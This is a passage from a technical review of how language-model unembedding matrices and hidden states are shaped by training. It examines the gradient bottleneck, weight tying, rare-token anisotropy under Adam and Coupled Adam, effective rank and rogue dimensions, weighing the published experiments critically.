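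| 64 | 0.04 | 45.2 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 0.07 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.20 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.29 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The claim of 16 times faster convergence compares the rank-4,096 model, which needed 700 million tokens to reach a given loss, with the rank-32 model, which needed 11 billion. But no practical language model has a head of rank 32. Between ranks of 1,024 and 4,096, the share of the norm kept by a random projection doubles, while the mean score rises by only 0.4 points. The validation losses still differed up to the highest rank, so increasing the rank continued to help, but with diminishing returns.

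A low-rank head also restricts which distributions the model can produce in the forward pass. In their notes, Godey and Artzi attribute the whole performance gap to the gradient bottleneck because the transformer is the same in every run. That doesn't follow, because a rank of 32 may well be too low to represent whole distributions, even if two dimensions are enough for the top token.

Murugan separated the two effects. In one set of runs, the model computed its logits with the ordinary matrix and updated that matrix normally, but the gradient passed to the hidden state was reduced in rank and rescaled to its normal size. In another set, the matrix itself had the lower rank. For a model of width 96 with a vocabulary of 8,192, halving the rank of the gradient raised the validation loss by 0.059 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.101), whereas halving the rank of the matrix raised it by 0.180. In a smaller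 model of width 32 that predicts bytes, cutting the rank to 4 raised the loss by 0.20 for the gradient and 0.29 for the matrix.

Narrowing the backward path alone therefore harms learning, but it accounted for only about a third of the damage in the larger of the two models. That model has 2.3 million parameters, nearly a thousand times fewer than Godey and Artzi's models, and the proportions could differ at their scale. The bottleneck claim implies that a model would benefit if more gradient directions reached the hidden state. The experiment cannot test this because it only removes directions that already reach it.

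Murugan also tested the role of g⊥. It has no immediate effect on h but changes the token vectors, because their gradient, g_a h, uses the full error. Removing g⊥ from the update of W raised the byte model's loss from 2.26 to 2.89, more than any other intervention. The loss rises because, without g⊥, every update to W is built from the existing columns of W, so the set of logit patterns available to the model can never expand beyond the random ones it started with. By changing W, g⊥ therefore influences which error signals reach h later in training.

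Godey and Artzi's other main experiment uses an artificial language in which each sequence is a single random symbol repeated 64 times. After the first symbol, the model only has to copy it, and two dimensions are enough to represent the solution for a vocabulary of any size. A transformer of width 576, trained on 41 million tokens, learned the language when the vocabulary was small. As the vocabulary size V increased, training became more sensitive to the learning rate, and at V = 131,072 none of the learning rates they tried worked.

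Murugan points out that having too few separate examples could also explain the failure at large V. At the largest vocabulary, each symbol occurs about 300 times but in only about five sequences, compared with about 625 sequences at V = 1,024. In a simplified model that had to learn a fixed mapping between symbols, repeating each example 64 times gave exactly the same loss as showing it once. With the total number of positions held constant, 128 separate sequences per symbol gave perfect accuracy and two gave 27%.

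This explanation is incomplete, because Godey and Artzi saw little difference when they repeated the experiment with tied matrices. In a tied model, a hidden state that stays close to its input embedding already tends to favour the right symbol, since a random vector has a much larger dot product with itself than with others. The model has less to learn about each symbol separately, so a shortage of examples should matter less. Repeating the experiment with the number of sequences per symbol held constant as V grows would help to show whether such a shortage explains the results.

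Attempts at a remedy have given mixed results. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W towards orthogonal columns, penalising misaligned logit updates, and sending the error back through a fixed random matrix, but all three slowed training. Murugan's additional feedback routes did no better than ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. In later work, Godey and Artzi had more success by adding a copying head. At 1.7 billion parameters, full-attention models with this head reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 times faster, and predictions improved even for tokens that the model did not copy. A better gradient to the transformer could explain this improvement, but the head also takes over copying that the transformer would otherwise have to do, which could free capacity for other predictions.

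The evidence so far shows that the rank of the output layer affects how fast a model learns, partly through the gradient. It doesn't show that 95 to 99% of the useful training signal is lost.

### Tying and the balance of gradients

A tied model applies both kinds of update to one table. Each row receives g_a h as a token vector at every position, whether or not its token occurs in the text. It also receives a gradient as an input embedding, but only where its token appears in the input, and this gradient first passes back through all the layers.

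Press and Wolf based their case for tying on recurrent networks. Among current transformers, most follow Qwen3's split by size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) lists the small Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 models as tied, whereas the larger Llama 3 models are untied. OLMo 3 is untied at every size. Gemma is an exception because it ties its matrices even at 27 billion parameters.

Evidence that tying harms large models is weaker than this pattern might suggest. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chung and others that compared multilingual BERT-style models. Untying raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7, but the untied model also had more parameters during pre-training, 269 million compared with 177 million.

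Their finding that a tied table resembles an untied output table more than an untied input table also holds when comparing nearest neighbours, which requires no fitted linear map. In OLMo-1B, on average 73% of a token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied table are also among its nearest neighbours in the untied output table, compared with 50% for the untied input table. The figures are 71% and 37% for Qwen3-4B (tied) against Qwen3-8B (untied), and 41% and 37% for GPT-Neo against Pythia, where the difference is much smaller.

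Like the two OLMo runs, the models in the other two pairs differ in more than tying. The Qwen models also differ in size, and GPT-Neo and Pythia also differ in vocabulary. Still, all three comparisons give the same ordering, which unrelated differences would be unlikely to produce.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the preference to stronger gradients from the output role. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, the output role supplied about 70% of the combined gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps. In the untied version, the output vectors also changed more than the input embeddings. By step 20,000, the output vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. Part of this difference may reflect how often the vectors receive a gradient, since a rare token's input embedding gets none in most batches.

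They then intervened by multiplying the input gradients by five and training for 10,000 steps:

| Tied OLMo-1B at step 10,000 | Similarity to untied input table | Similarity to untied output table | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 | 35.7 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 | 36.6 |

The table moved in the predicted direction, and Lopardo and colleagues take this as proof that the gradient imbalance causes the output-like structure. But the change is very small and comes from a single run of each kind. If the input role supplies 30% of the gradient norm, multiplying it by five should raise its share to about 68%, other things being equal, yet the table still resembled an output table far more than an input table. Gradient size therefore seems to explain only a little of the resemblance. A more likely reason, though nobody has tested it, is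 that the output role constrains the token vectors more than the input role does. The loss depends directly on the angles between token vectors and final hidden states, whereas the first layer can adapt its weights to almost any set of distinct input embeddings.

If the shared table is mostly an unembedding, it may serve the early layers poorly. To test this, Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer so that the unembedding can predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state. At the input of OLMo-1B, the predictions differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. The difference at the input was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo, which is tied, and 7 bits for Pythia, which is untied. For the tied and untied Qwen3 models, it was about 25 and 12 bits.

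The largest of these values suggest that the fitting had not finished. If the divergence is taken in the usual direction, a map that made every token equally likely would score at most log₂ V bits, which is under 18 even for the larger vocabulary of Qwen3.5. A score of 25 bits is worse than that. Both models in each pair were fitted for the same number of steps, and tied models may just need more. Lopardo and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers could make up for a poor start, so the gap does not establish that tying makes the finished model worse.

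The output bias also complicates comparisons between families. *Representational Capacity* reports the mean cosine similarity between pairs of input embeddings, plus two standard deviations, for several dozen models. This value is 0.06 for Qwen3-8B and 0.21 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.29 for Llama 3.2 3B. Nearly all the models above 0.2 are tied. Model size varies along with tying, and there are exceptions on both sides, but much of the difference could arise because the measurement covers a pure input table in untied models and what is largely an output table in tied ones. When output vectors are closely aligned, a tied model carries that alignment into the residual stream through every input embedding, while an untied model's first layer never receives those vectors.

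## Why token vectors come to point the same way

Random vectors in many dimensions have cosine similarities close to zero, but trained token vectors can point in similar directions. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined the shared table of a tied Transformer that translates English into German. Almost every pair of token vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional projection the vocabulary lay in a narrow cone to one side of the origin. They named this representation degeneration.

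They also plotted word vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns from neighbouring words, and the ten class vectors of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Both sets spread out around the origin. The digit network also ends in a matrix and a softmax, so this output step does not always produce a cone. Something about language or how people train language models must contribute.

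### Measuring the spread

Anisotropy means that a set of vectors spreads unevenly over directions. Researchers put a number on it in several ways, which can disagree. The simplest is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens:

mean cosine = 1 / (V(V − 1)) · Σ_{a≠b} ŵ_a · ŵ_b,

where ŵ_a is the token vector w_a divided by its length. Gao and colleagues show that the sum equals ‖Σ_a ŵ_a‖² − V. For a large vocabulary, the mean cosine is therefore almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector. It detects a shared direction and nothing else. If half the token vectors were (1,0) and half were (−1,0), the mean cosine would be about zero, although all of them lie on one line.

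The isotropy score compares a sum of exponentials across directions:

I(W) = min_c Z(c) / max_c Z(c), with Z(c) = Σ_a exp(c · w_a).

Here c runs over the d singular directions of W. These are perpendicular unit vectors that W stretches by different factors, called its singular values. A score of 1 means Z is the same for all of them. The score depends on the lengths of the token vectors as well as their directions. Shrinking every token vector towards zero brings every exponential close to 1, so the score approaches 1 even if all the token vectors point the same way.

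Effective rank measures over how many directions the matrix is spread. With singular values σ_k and shares q_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k q_k ln q_k).

The effective rank equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and d if all are equal, and researchers often give it as a percentage of d. In a wide matrix, it changes little when the token vectors share a direction. For example, adding the same unit vector to random unit token vectors in 2,560 dimensions raises their mean cosine from 0 to 0.5. The effective rank falls only from about 100% to 94%, because the shift enlarges just one of the 2,560 singular values.

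A common shift can change all three measures but, as the common-shift identity showed, it changes no prediction.

### The argument from rare tokens

Gao and colleagues explain the cone by the way training treats rare tokens. Their argument has four premises:

1. Almost every token is almost always the wrong answer. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the words in their training text.
2. At each position, training pushes the vector of a wrong token a against the hidden state, by an amount proportional to p_a.
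3. The final hidden states lie to one side of the origin, so some direction points away from all of them.
4. Two rare tokens are wrong in nearly the same contexts. They receive nearly the same pushes and end up close together.

The formal version starts with a token that never occurs in the training text. If all other parameters stay fixed, the average loss over M hidden states depends on the token's vector w only through

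(1/M) Σ_i log(exp(h_i · w) + C_i),

where C_i is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. Lowering any of the dot products h_i · w lowers the loss. Suppose there is a vector v with v · h_i < 0 for every i, which the paper calls a uniformly negative direction. Moving w along v lowers all the dot products at once, so the loss keeps falling as w grows longer and never reaches a minimum.

A direction v that has a negative dot product with every hidden state exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. If the hull contains the origin, some weighted average of the hidden states is zero, so its dot product with v is zero. But that dot product is also a weighted average of negative numbers, which cannot be zero. If the hull does not contain the origin, some flat surface through the origin has the whole hull on one side, and v can be perpendicular to the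 surface and point to the other side. For example, v = (−1,0) has a negative dot product with both (2,0) and (1,1). If the model also produces the hidden state (−3,−1), the three states add up to zero and no direction works.

Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation almost guarantees this condition. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result, then multiplies coordinate k by a learned weight g_k and adds a learned constant b_k. Before the last two operations the coordinates sum to zero, so every final hidden state satisfies

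Σ_k h_k / g_k = Σ_k b_k / g_k.

The right-hand side is the same in every context, so unless it is zero, all the hidden states lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin.

This is correct but weaker than it looks, because the surface could pass very close to the origin. The argument also depends on the constants b_k. The simpler normalisation described earlier has no such constants, so in models that use it, the architecture doesn't guarantee that hidden states share a direction, and this has to be measured.

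Where the argument applies, the drift may have a harmless cause. The direction the argument gives has the same dot product with every hidden state, so moving a token vector along it lowers the token's logit equally in every context, as an output bias would. A model without output biases can use this direction to give rare tokens lower logits.

The existence of a uniformly negative direction does not by itself make rare tokens point the same way. If every hidden state is (2,0), then (−1,5) and (−1,−5) are both uniformly negative, and their cosine similarity is −0.92. Gao and colleagues therefore add a theorem about tokens that do occur, but only in a small share ε of the sentences. It bounds the squared distance between the best vector for the whole text and the best vector for the sentences without the token by

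4εB / (α − ε(α + β)).

Here α is the least upward curvature of the loss on the sentences without the token. On the sentences that contain it, B limits the size of the loss and β limits its downward curvature. The distance shrinks as ε shrinks. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their best vectors should be close. The bound requires α to be positive, but the loss for an absent token flattens out along a uniformly negative direction. A penalty on long vectors, such as weight decay, can add the missing curvature.

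### What happens when rare tokens stop moving

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens by intervening in training. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary into 30% frequent, 50% medium and 20% rare tokens. Early in training, the rare tokens' vectors drifted away from the rest, and the other groups' vectors followed.

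Yu and colleagues then froze the rare token vectors at their random starting values. The frozen vectors stayed well spread, as expected, but the isotropy score of the frequent tokens also rose, from 0.43 to 0.84, although training still updated them as usual. When they unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, the isotropy of the rare group fell steeply, that of the frequent group fell afterward, and the two groups became more similar. Rare tokens therefore seem to start the drift for the whole vocabulary.

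The gradient on a rare token's vector can be split into three parts, according to which token is correct at each position. The first part moves the vector towards hidden states where that token is correct. The second moves it away from hidden states where a frequent or medium-frequency token is correct, and the third moves it away from those where another rare token is correct. In an experiment, blocking only the third part barely changed overall isotropy (0.32 compared with 0.29). The second part caused most of the damage. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with it active as with it blocked.

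This supports the idea that a rare token's vector gets pushed because the token is almost always a wrong answer. It doesn't explain why pushing some tokens' vectors moves the average vector of the whole vocabulary, since the same gradient pulls the correct token's vector the other way.

### Why the average token vector moves

The theorem about absent tokens holds every other token vector fixed, but in real training they all move together. Adding the same vector to every token vector leaves the output loss unchanged, so the gradient of that loss cannot move the average token vector.

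Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, make this precise. The prediction errors g_a at a position sum to zero, so the gradients of the token vectors do too:

Σ_a g_a h = (Σ_a p_a − 1) h = 0.

Plain gradient descent multiplies every token vector's gradient by the same learning rate η. Because these gradients sum to zero, the updates do too, so the average token vector stays where it started even while individual vectors move a long way. Momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, does not change this.

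Adam rescales the updates. For every parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the two cancel except for the sign, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by the same distance η. In the four-token example with h = (2,0) and B as the correct token, the updates along the first coordinate are:

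| Token | Prediction error | Gradient descent | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | −1.55η | −η |
| B | −0.90 | +1.79η | +η |
| C | 0.01 | −0.03η | −η |
| D | 0.10 | −0.21η | −η |
| Average of the four updates | | 0 | −0.5η |

Under gradient descent, the pull on B exactly balances the pushes on A, C and D, so the average token vector doesn't move. Under Adam, C moves as far as B even though C's error is about 60 times smaller, so the average moves against the hidden state. With a large vocabulary, all but one of the token vectors move against the hidden state, so the average moves by almost the full η on this first step.

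Later steps depend on each token's gradient history. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured Adam's running average of squared gradients at ten points in the training of three models and found it roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, with a mean R² of 0.85. Because Adam divides by the square root of this average, the vector of a token that is 10,000 times rarer moves about 100 times as far for the same averaged gradient. Adam therefore amplifies the pushes on rare tokens far more than the pulls on common ones.

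In their fuller explanation, training does push the vectors of rare tokens against the hidden states, but this shifts the whole vocabulary only if the optimiser scales updates differently for different tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also cite a 2021 study by Daniel Biś and others, which found that token vectors are nearly isotropic around their average. On that account, the "narrow cone" is mostly an ordinary cloud of vectors whose centre has moved away from the origin.

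### The Coupled Adam experiments

Coupled Adam differs from standard Adam only in how it updates token vectors. It replaces each token's average squared gradient with the mean over the vocabulary, so all tokens get the same scaling and their updates again sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the two optimisers in models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, all with tied embeddings. For each setting, they trained the smaller models three times and the two largest once. The table shows the length of the average token vector divided by the average length of the token vectors, and the test loss.

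| Model and training tokens | Relative length of average, Adam | Relative length of average, Coupled | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

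The change removed most of the shift in every case, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling causes it. But these models were trained without weight decay on the token vectors, so nothing in the standard runs pulled the average back towards zero. The shift might be smaller in models trained with weight decay on these vectors.

Other measurements fit the rare-token account. Under standard Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. In the 125-million-parameter model after 20 billion tokens, the correlation between vector length and token frequency was −0.66 with standard Adam and +0.77 with Coupled Adam. The average vector also grew longer with training, from 1.10 in models trained on 5 billion tokens to 2.14 in those trained on 20 billion.

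In the models trained with standard Adam, the isotropy score adds little information beyond the length of the average token vector, μ. If the token vectors all lie close to μ, then Z(c) is about V · exp(c · μ), and the score is about exp(−‖μ‖). This formula matches the published score to within 0.05 for all 13 combinations of model and data size in this group.

### How tying changes the argument

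The cancellation applies only to the gradients from the output. A tied table also receives gradients from its use as the input embedding, and these need not sum to zero. Adding the same vector to every token vector changes a tied model's input embeddings, so the loss can depend on the average token vector, and even plain gradient descent could move that average.

The evidence suggests this effect is small. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained the token vectors of the tied 125-million-parameter model by gradient descent with momentum, using a separately tuned step size. After 20 billion tokens, the average of the token vectors was 2% as long as a typical token vector, compared with 82% under Adam. They suspect that tying causes the shift that remains in the largest Coupled Adam models, but they did not train untied versions to check.

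A 2024 study by Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer found large Pythia models more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the lack of tying. But Stollenwerk and colleagues found that untied models trained at high learning rates can also develop a large shift in their token vectors, which caused a practical problem.

### Large logits and failed training runs

The average logit in a context is the dot product of the average token vector with the final hidden state. As the average vector grows in the direction of the hidden states or opposite to them, all the logits move away from zero together. Large logits bring rounding errors, which can make training fail.

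Stollenwerk and colleagues tested two ways of keeping the average token vector near zero. One subtracts the average from every row after each training step. The other adds a penalty to the loss, equal to 0.0001 times the squared length of the average. They trained tied and untied models with 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method they computed the learning rate sensitivity, which is the average gap between the loss at each learning rate and the best loss, so it is close to zero for a method that tolerates high learning rates.

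| Method, untied models | Range of learning rate sensitivity over five sizes |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 0.31–0.51 |
| Weight decay | 0.10–0.38 |
| Penalty on the softmax denominator (z-loss) | 0.03–0.24 |
| Soft-capping of logits | 0.02–0.07 |
| Penalty on the average token vector | 0.03–0.06 |
| Subtracting the average token vector | 0.03–0.06 |

In an untied model, subtracting the average token vector leaves every probability and gradient unchanged in exact arithmetic, so it can help only by reducing rounding error. Its success is therefore good evidence that the common shift made the ordinary runs fail. This reasoning does not apply to tied models, because subtraction also changes their input embeddings, but the results there were similar.

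The harm appeared mainly at learning rates well above the best ones for training. Stollenwerk and colleagues use such rates because earlier work found that they make small models fail in the same ways that large models fail at normal rates. They did not test large models directly. Soft-capping also worked about as well as centring, even though it doesn't stop the average vector from growing, so a model can train well despite the shift if something else limits the logits.

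### Does degeneration make predictions worse?

Gao and colleagues thought that a narrow cone limits what a model can express, and proposed adding the mean cosine to the loss as a penalty. The penalty lowered a recurrent language model's test perplexity on WikiText-2, a smaller set of Wikipedia articles, from 65.8 to 64.1. It also raised the BLEU scores of base-size Transformers, which measure overlap with a reference translation, from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English.

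These gains do not show that the cone was the problem. The recurrent model was trained with a form of plain gradient descent, and its output gradients could not have shifted the average token vector, so the penalty may have helped it in some other way. The penalty can also miss forms of degeneration. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration can still occur despite it under certain conditions.

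Reducing the pushes on rare tokens has a clearer effect, though it helps rare tokens and slightly hurts frequent ones. Yu and colleagues scaled down the push on each rare token from positions where it was not the answer, with the largest reduction for the rarest tokens. The isotropy score rose from 0.38 to 0.81, and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75. Perplexity on frequent tokens rose from 13.30 to 13.35, and overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The generated text contained 345 different rare tokens, compared with 91 before the change and 300 in human text.

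The Coupled Adam results support the same conclusion. In the models with more than a billion parameters, removing most of the shift raised the loss by about 0.015 in the shorter runs and lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002 in the longer ones. The decreases in the longer runs are so small, and come from one run each, that they could easily be chance. In the smaller models, Coupled Adam lowered the loss by up to 0.06, but it also changes how fast the vectors for common tokens train relative to those for rare tokens, so the improvement may not come from the geometry.

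In another experiment in the same paper, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised and lowered the step size of the token vectors under Coupled Adam by factors of up to nearly six. The isotropy score ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The score fell because the vectors were long. They did not share a direction, since even at the lowest score their average was only 6% as long as a typical token vector.

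Token vectors did represent word similarity better. In the 125-million-parameter model after 20 billion tokens, the correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings of word pairs rose from 0.05 to 0.57. This matters to researchers who compare raw vectors, but they may learn little about the model from it, because a large common component brings all cosines close together and hides the differences between them. Subtracting the average vector from the standard model's token vectors before computing cosines might recover much of the lost correlation.

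### Effective rank and training choices

Besides sharing a direction, token vectors can be unevenly spread by concentrating in a few directions, which lowers the effective rank of the unembedding. Earlier studies of the Pythia models had linked low effective rank to poor performance, but those models share most of their training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate and amount of weight decay across their 108 small models, which follow the design of OLMo. These models have 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

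Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80% of the maximum. Among the smallest models, with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest effective rank.

Training settings can explain much of this. Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank without reliably improving the loss, and weaker weight decay gave a much lower rank. Several models had a high rank but a poor loss. These had trained on few tokens in large batches, so they had received few updates. A random matrix has nearly full effective rank, so a high value may partly mean that the unembedding has changed little from its random initialization.

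Weight decay may matter because it is one of the few forces that can reverse a shift shared by all token vectors, which the output loss does not penalize. Kulkarni and colleagues found that mean cosine and effective rank moved together in these models, although the two can vary separately in principle. The isotropy score was largely unrelated to either.

Effective rank also predicted performance after pre-training poorly. A model's loss on text like its training data was a better predictor of its loss on unfamiliar text. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the models further on Python code, effective rank did not reliably predict how well the models learned the code, and it had almost no relation to how much of the original text they forgot.

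Low-precision storage was the main exception. When Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer bits, among the smallest models, those with lower effective rank lost more performance. Some models with weak weight decay had performed well before rounding despite extremely low rank, but deteriorated severely afterward. The relationship was inconsistent at 75 million parameters. As with the common shift and training failures, the geometry was most clearly harmful when numerical precision was limited.

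### The dispute over saturation

Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse towards the end of training, an effect known as saturation. Nathan Godey and others argued in 2024 that the low rank of the unembedding causes it. If so, the geometry of token vectors would limit how long a small model can usefully train.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training an OLMo model with 14 million parameters to match Pythia-14M. The architectures differed only in that the OLMo model ran attention and the feed-forward network one after the other, whereas Pythia ran them in parallel. Late in training, the loss of Pythia-14M rose as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. Saturation is therefore not inevitable in a model of this size, and width and vocabulary alone do not explain it.

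They also trained the OLMo model on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. Its effective rank gradually fell well below that of the longer OLMo run, but the loss did not rise. A low effective rank is therefore not sufficient for saturation over a run of that length. Pythia trained for far longer, so we can't tell from the short run whether a model with such a low rank would eventually get worse.

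Kulkarni and colleagues call low effective rank neither necessary nor sufficient for loss to rise. The comparison does not establish that it is unnecessary, because the only model whose loss rose also lost rank at the same time. A sudden collapse might still do harm that a gradual one does not. Alternatively, the parallel layers or the unusually large top singular value of Pythia-14M's unembedding might cause both the collapse and the rising loss. To separate these explanations, someone would have to prevent the late drop in rank in Pythia-14M and see whether its loss still rises.

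## Anisotropy of hidden states and rogue dimensions

Hidden states can also point in similar directions. In *How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Kawin Ethayarajh compared the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produce for words in running text. The vectors of randomly chosen words had a high cosine similarity, and in the last layer of GPT-2 almost any two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In the later layers, the vectors for one word in two different sentences were hardly more similar than those for two unrelated words.

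The anisotropy of hidden states needs a separate explanation from the cone of token vectors, though the two look similar. The model computes a new hidden state at every position, and adding the same vector to all final hidden states generally changes the predictions, whereas adding the same vector to all token vectors does not. Most hidden states also belong to earlier layers and never reach the unembedding directly.

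### A few coordinates produce most of the cosine

The cosine similarity of two hidden states u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over many random pairs of hidden states. These averages add up to the mean cosine, so each one is that coordinate's contribution to it. If all coordinates contributed equally in a model of width 768, each would supply 0.13% of the mean cosine.

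One large coordinate can outweigh all the others in the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose 767 coordinates hold independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last coordinate is always 50. The random coordinates add about zero to the dot product of two such vectors, while the fixed one adds 2,500. Each vector has a squared length of about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267, so the cosine is about 2,500 / 3,267 = 0.77, although the vectors are otherwise unrelated. Without the fixed coordinate, the cosine would be zero, give or take 0.04.

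Timkey and van Schijndel examined four 12-layer models of width 768, using 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia articles. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation between the original cosines and those computed without the top coordinate. A low value means this one coordinate largely determines which pairs count as similar.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from second | Share from third | r² without top coordinate |
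|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 0.82 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| BERT, 12 | 0.37 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.88 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.03 |

These coordinates are called rogue dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of them contribute 97% of the mean cosine similarity. The older word2vec and GloVe word vectors had mean cosine similarities of 0.13 and 0.10, and no coordinate contributed more than 11% of either.

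Rogue dimensions can have a large average and a large variance. The top coordinate in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others stay near zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the top coordinate were always 180, the mean cosine would be about 0.99. The measured mean is 0.88, so the coordinate varies between positions, which is why it also controls the differences between pairs.

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space. They report that without the top five coordinates, the mean cosine is at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Their own figures contradict this for GPT-2's embedding layer, where the mean cosine is 0.48 and the largest coordinate contributes only 5% of it. The shared component in that layer is spread over many coordinates. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, at least part of this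 component is probably the drift of token vectors, which the input embeddings carry into the residual stream.

### What standardising does

A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate over a collection of hidden states, by subtracting its mean μ_k and dividing by its standard deviation σ_k:

h̃_k = (h_k − μ_k) / σ_k.

After standardisation, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate the cosine through its size. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this helps by comparing cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs, representing each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising raised the correlation in nearly all layers; the exceptions were the early layers of BERT.

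Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much that they still dominate after centring. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

Earlier studies had found that the last layers represented word meaning worse than the middle ones. After standardising, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better, so they already contained information that the raw cosine did not show. Removing five coordinates also reversed Ethayarajh's second finding, making occurrences of the same word clearly more similar than random words.

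### Three patterns that look alike

A high cosine or an extreme value can come from a shared mean vector spread over many coordinates, from a rogue dimension present at most positions, or from a massive activation at a few positions. The following calculation adds each pattern to otherwise random vectors with 768 coordinates of unit variance:

| Pattern | Values | Mean cosine | Mean cosine without the largest coordinate |
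|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out mean | Every coordinate averages 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rogue dimension | One coordinate is 50 at every position | 0.77 | 0 |
| Massive activation | One coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 128 positions | Below 0.001 | 0 |

A massive activation barely affects the mean cosine because two randomly chosen positions are almost never both first in their sequence. It has a much larger effect on measures that depend on vector length. In the example, it gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 88, compared with 1 for the others.

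GPT-2 seems to combine the patterns. In layers 2 to 11, hidden states at the first position have a mean cosine above 0.99 with one another, while those at other positions have a mean cosine of 0.62. In layer 9, after the few coordinates with the highest variance are removed, Euclidean distances between hidden states barely correlate with the original distances (r² = 0.002). Cosines correlate much more strongly with their original values after the few coordinates that contribute most to them are removed (r² = 0.49), as we would expect if a few positions had extreme values. The exact number of coordinates removed is uncertain because the published results for three and five are identical in every transformer layer, which suggests a copying error.

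The spread-out mean and the rogue dimension differ only in the choice of axes. Rotating the axes leaves every cosine unchanged, so a rotation could make the second row of the table look very similar to the first. An explanation of rogue dimensions must therefore cover both why hidden states share a large component and why that component lies along a few coordinates.

### Token frequency and the output step

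The output step gives final hidden states a reason to share a component. Averaged over N positions, the push that gradient descent gives them is

(1/N) Σ_i (w_{y_i} − Σ_a p_ia w_a) = Σ_a (f_a − p̄_a) w_a,

where y_i is the correct token at position i, f_a is the share of positions at which token a comes next, and p̄_a is the average probability that the model gives it. Early in training, the model gives all tokens similar probabilities. The difference f_a − p̄_a is then positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so all final hidden states move towards the vectors of common tokens. The shared push vanishes once the average predictions match the token frequencies.

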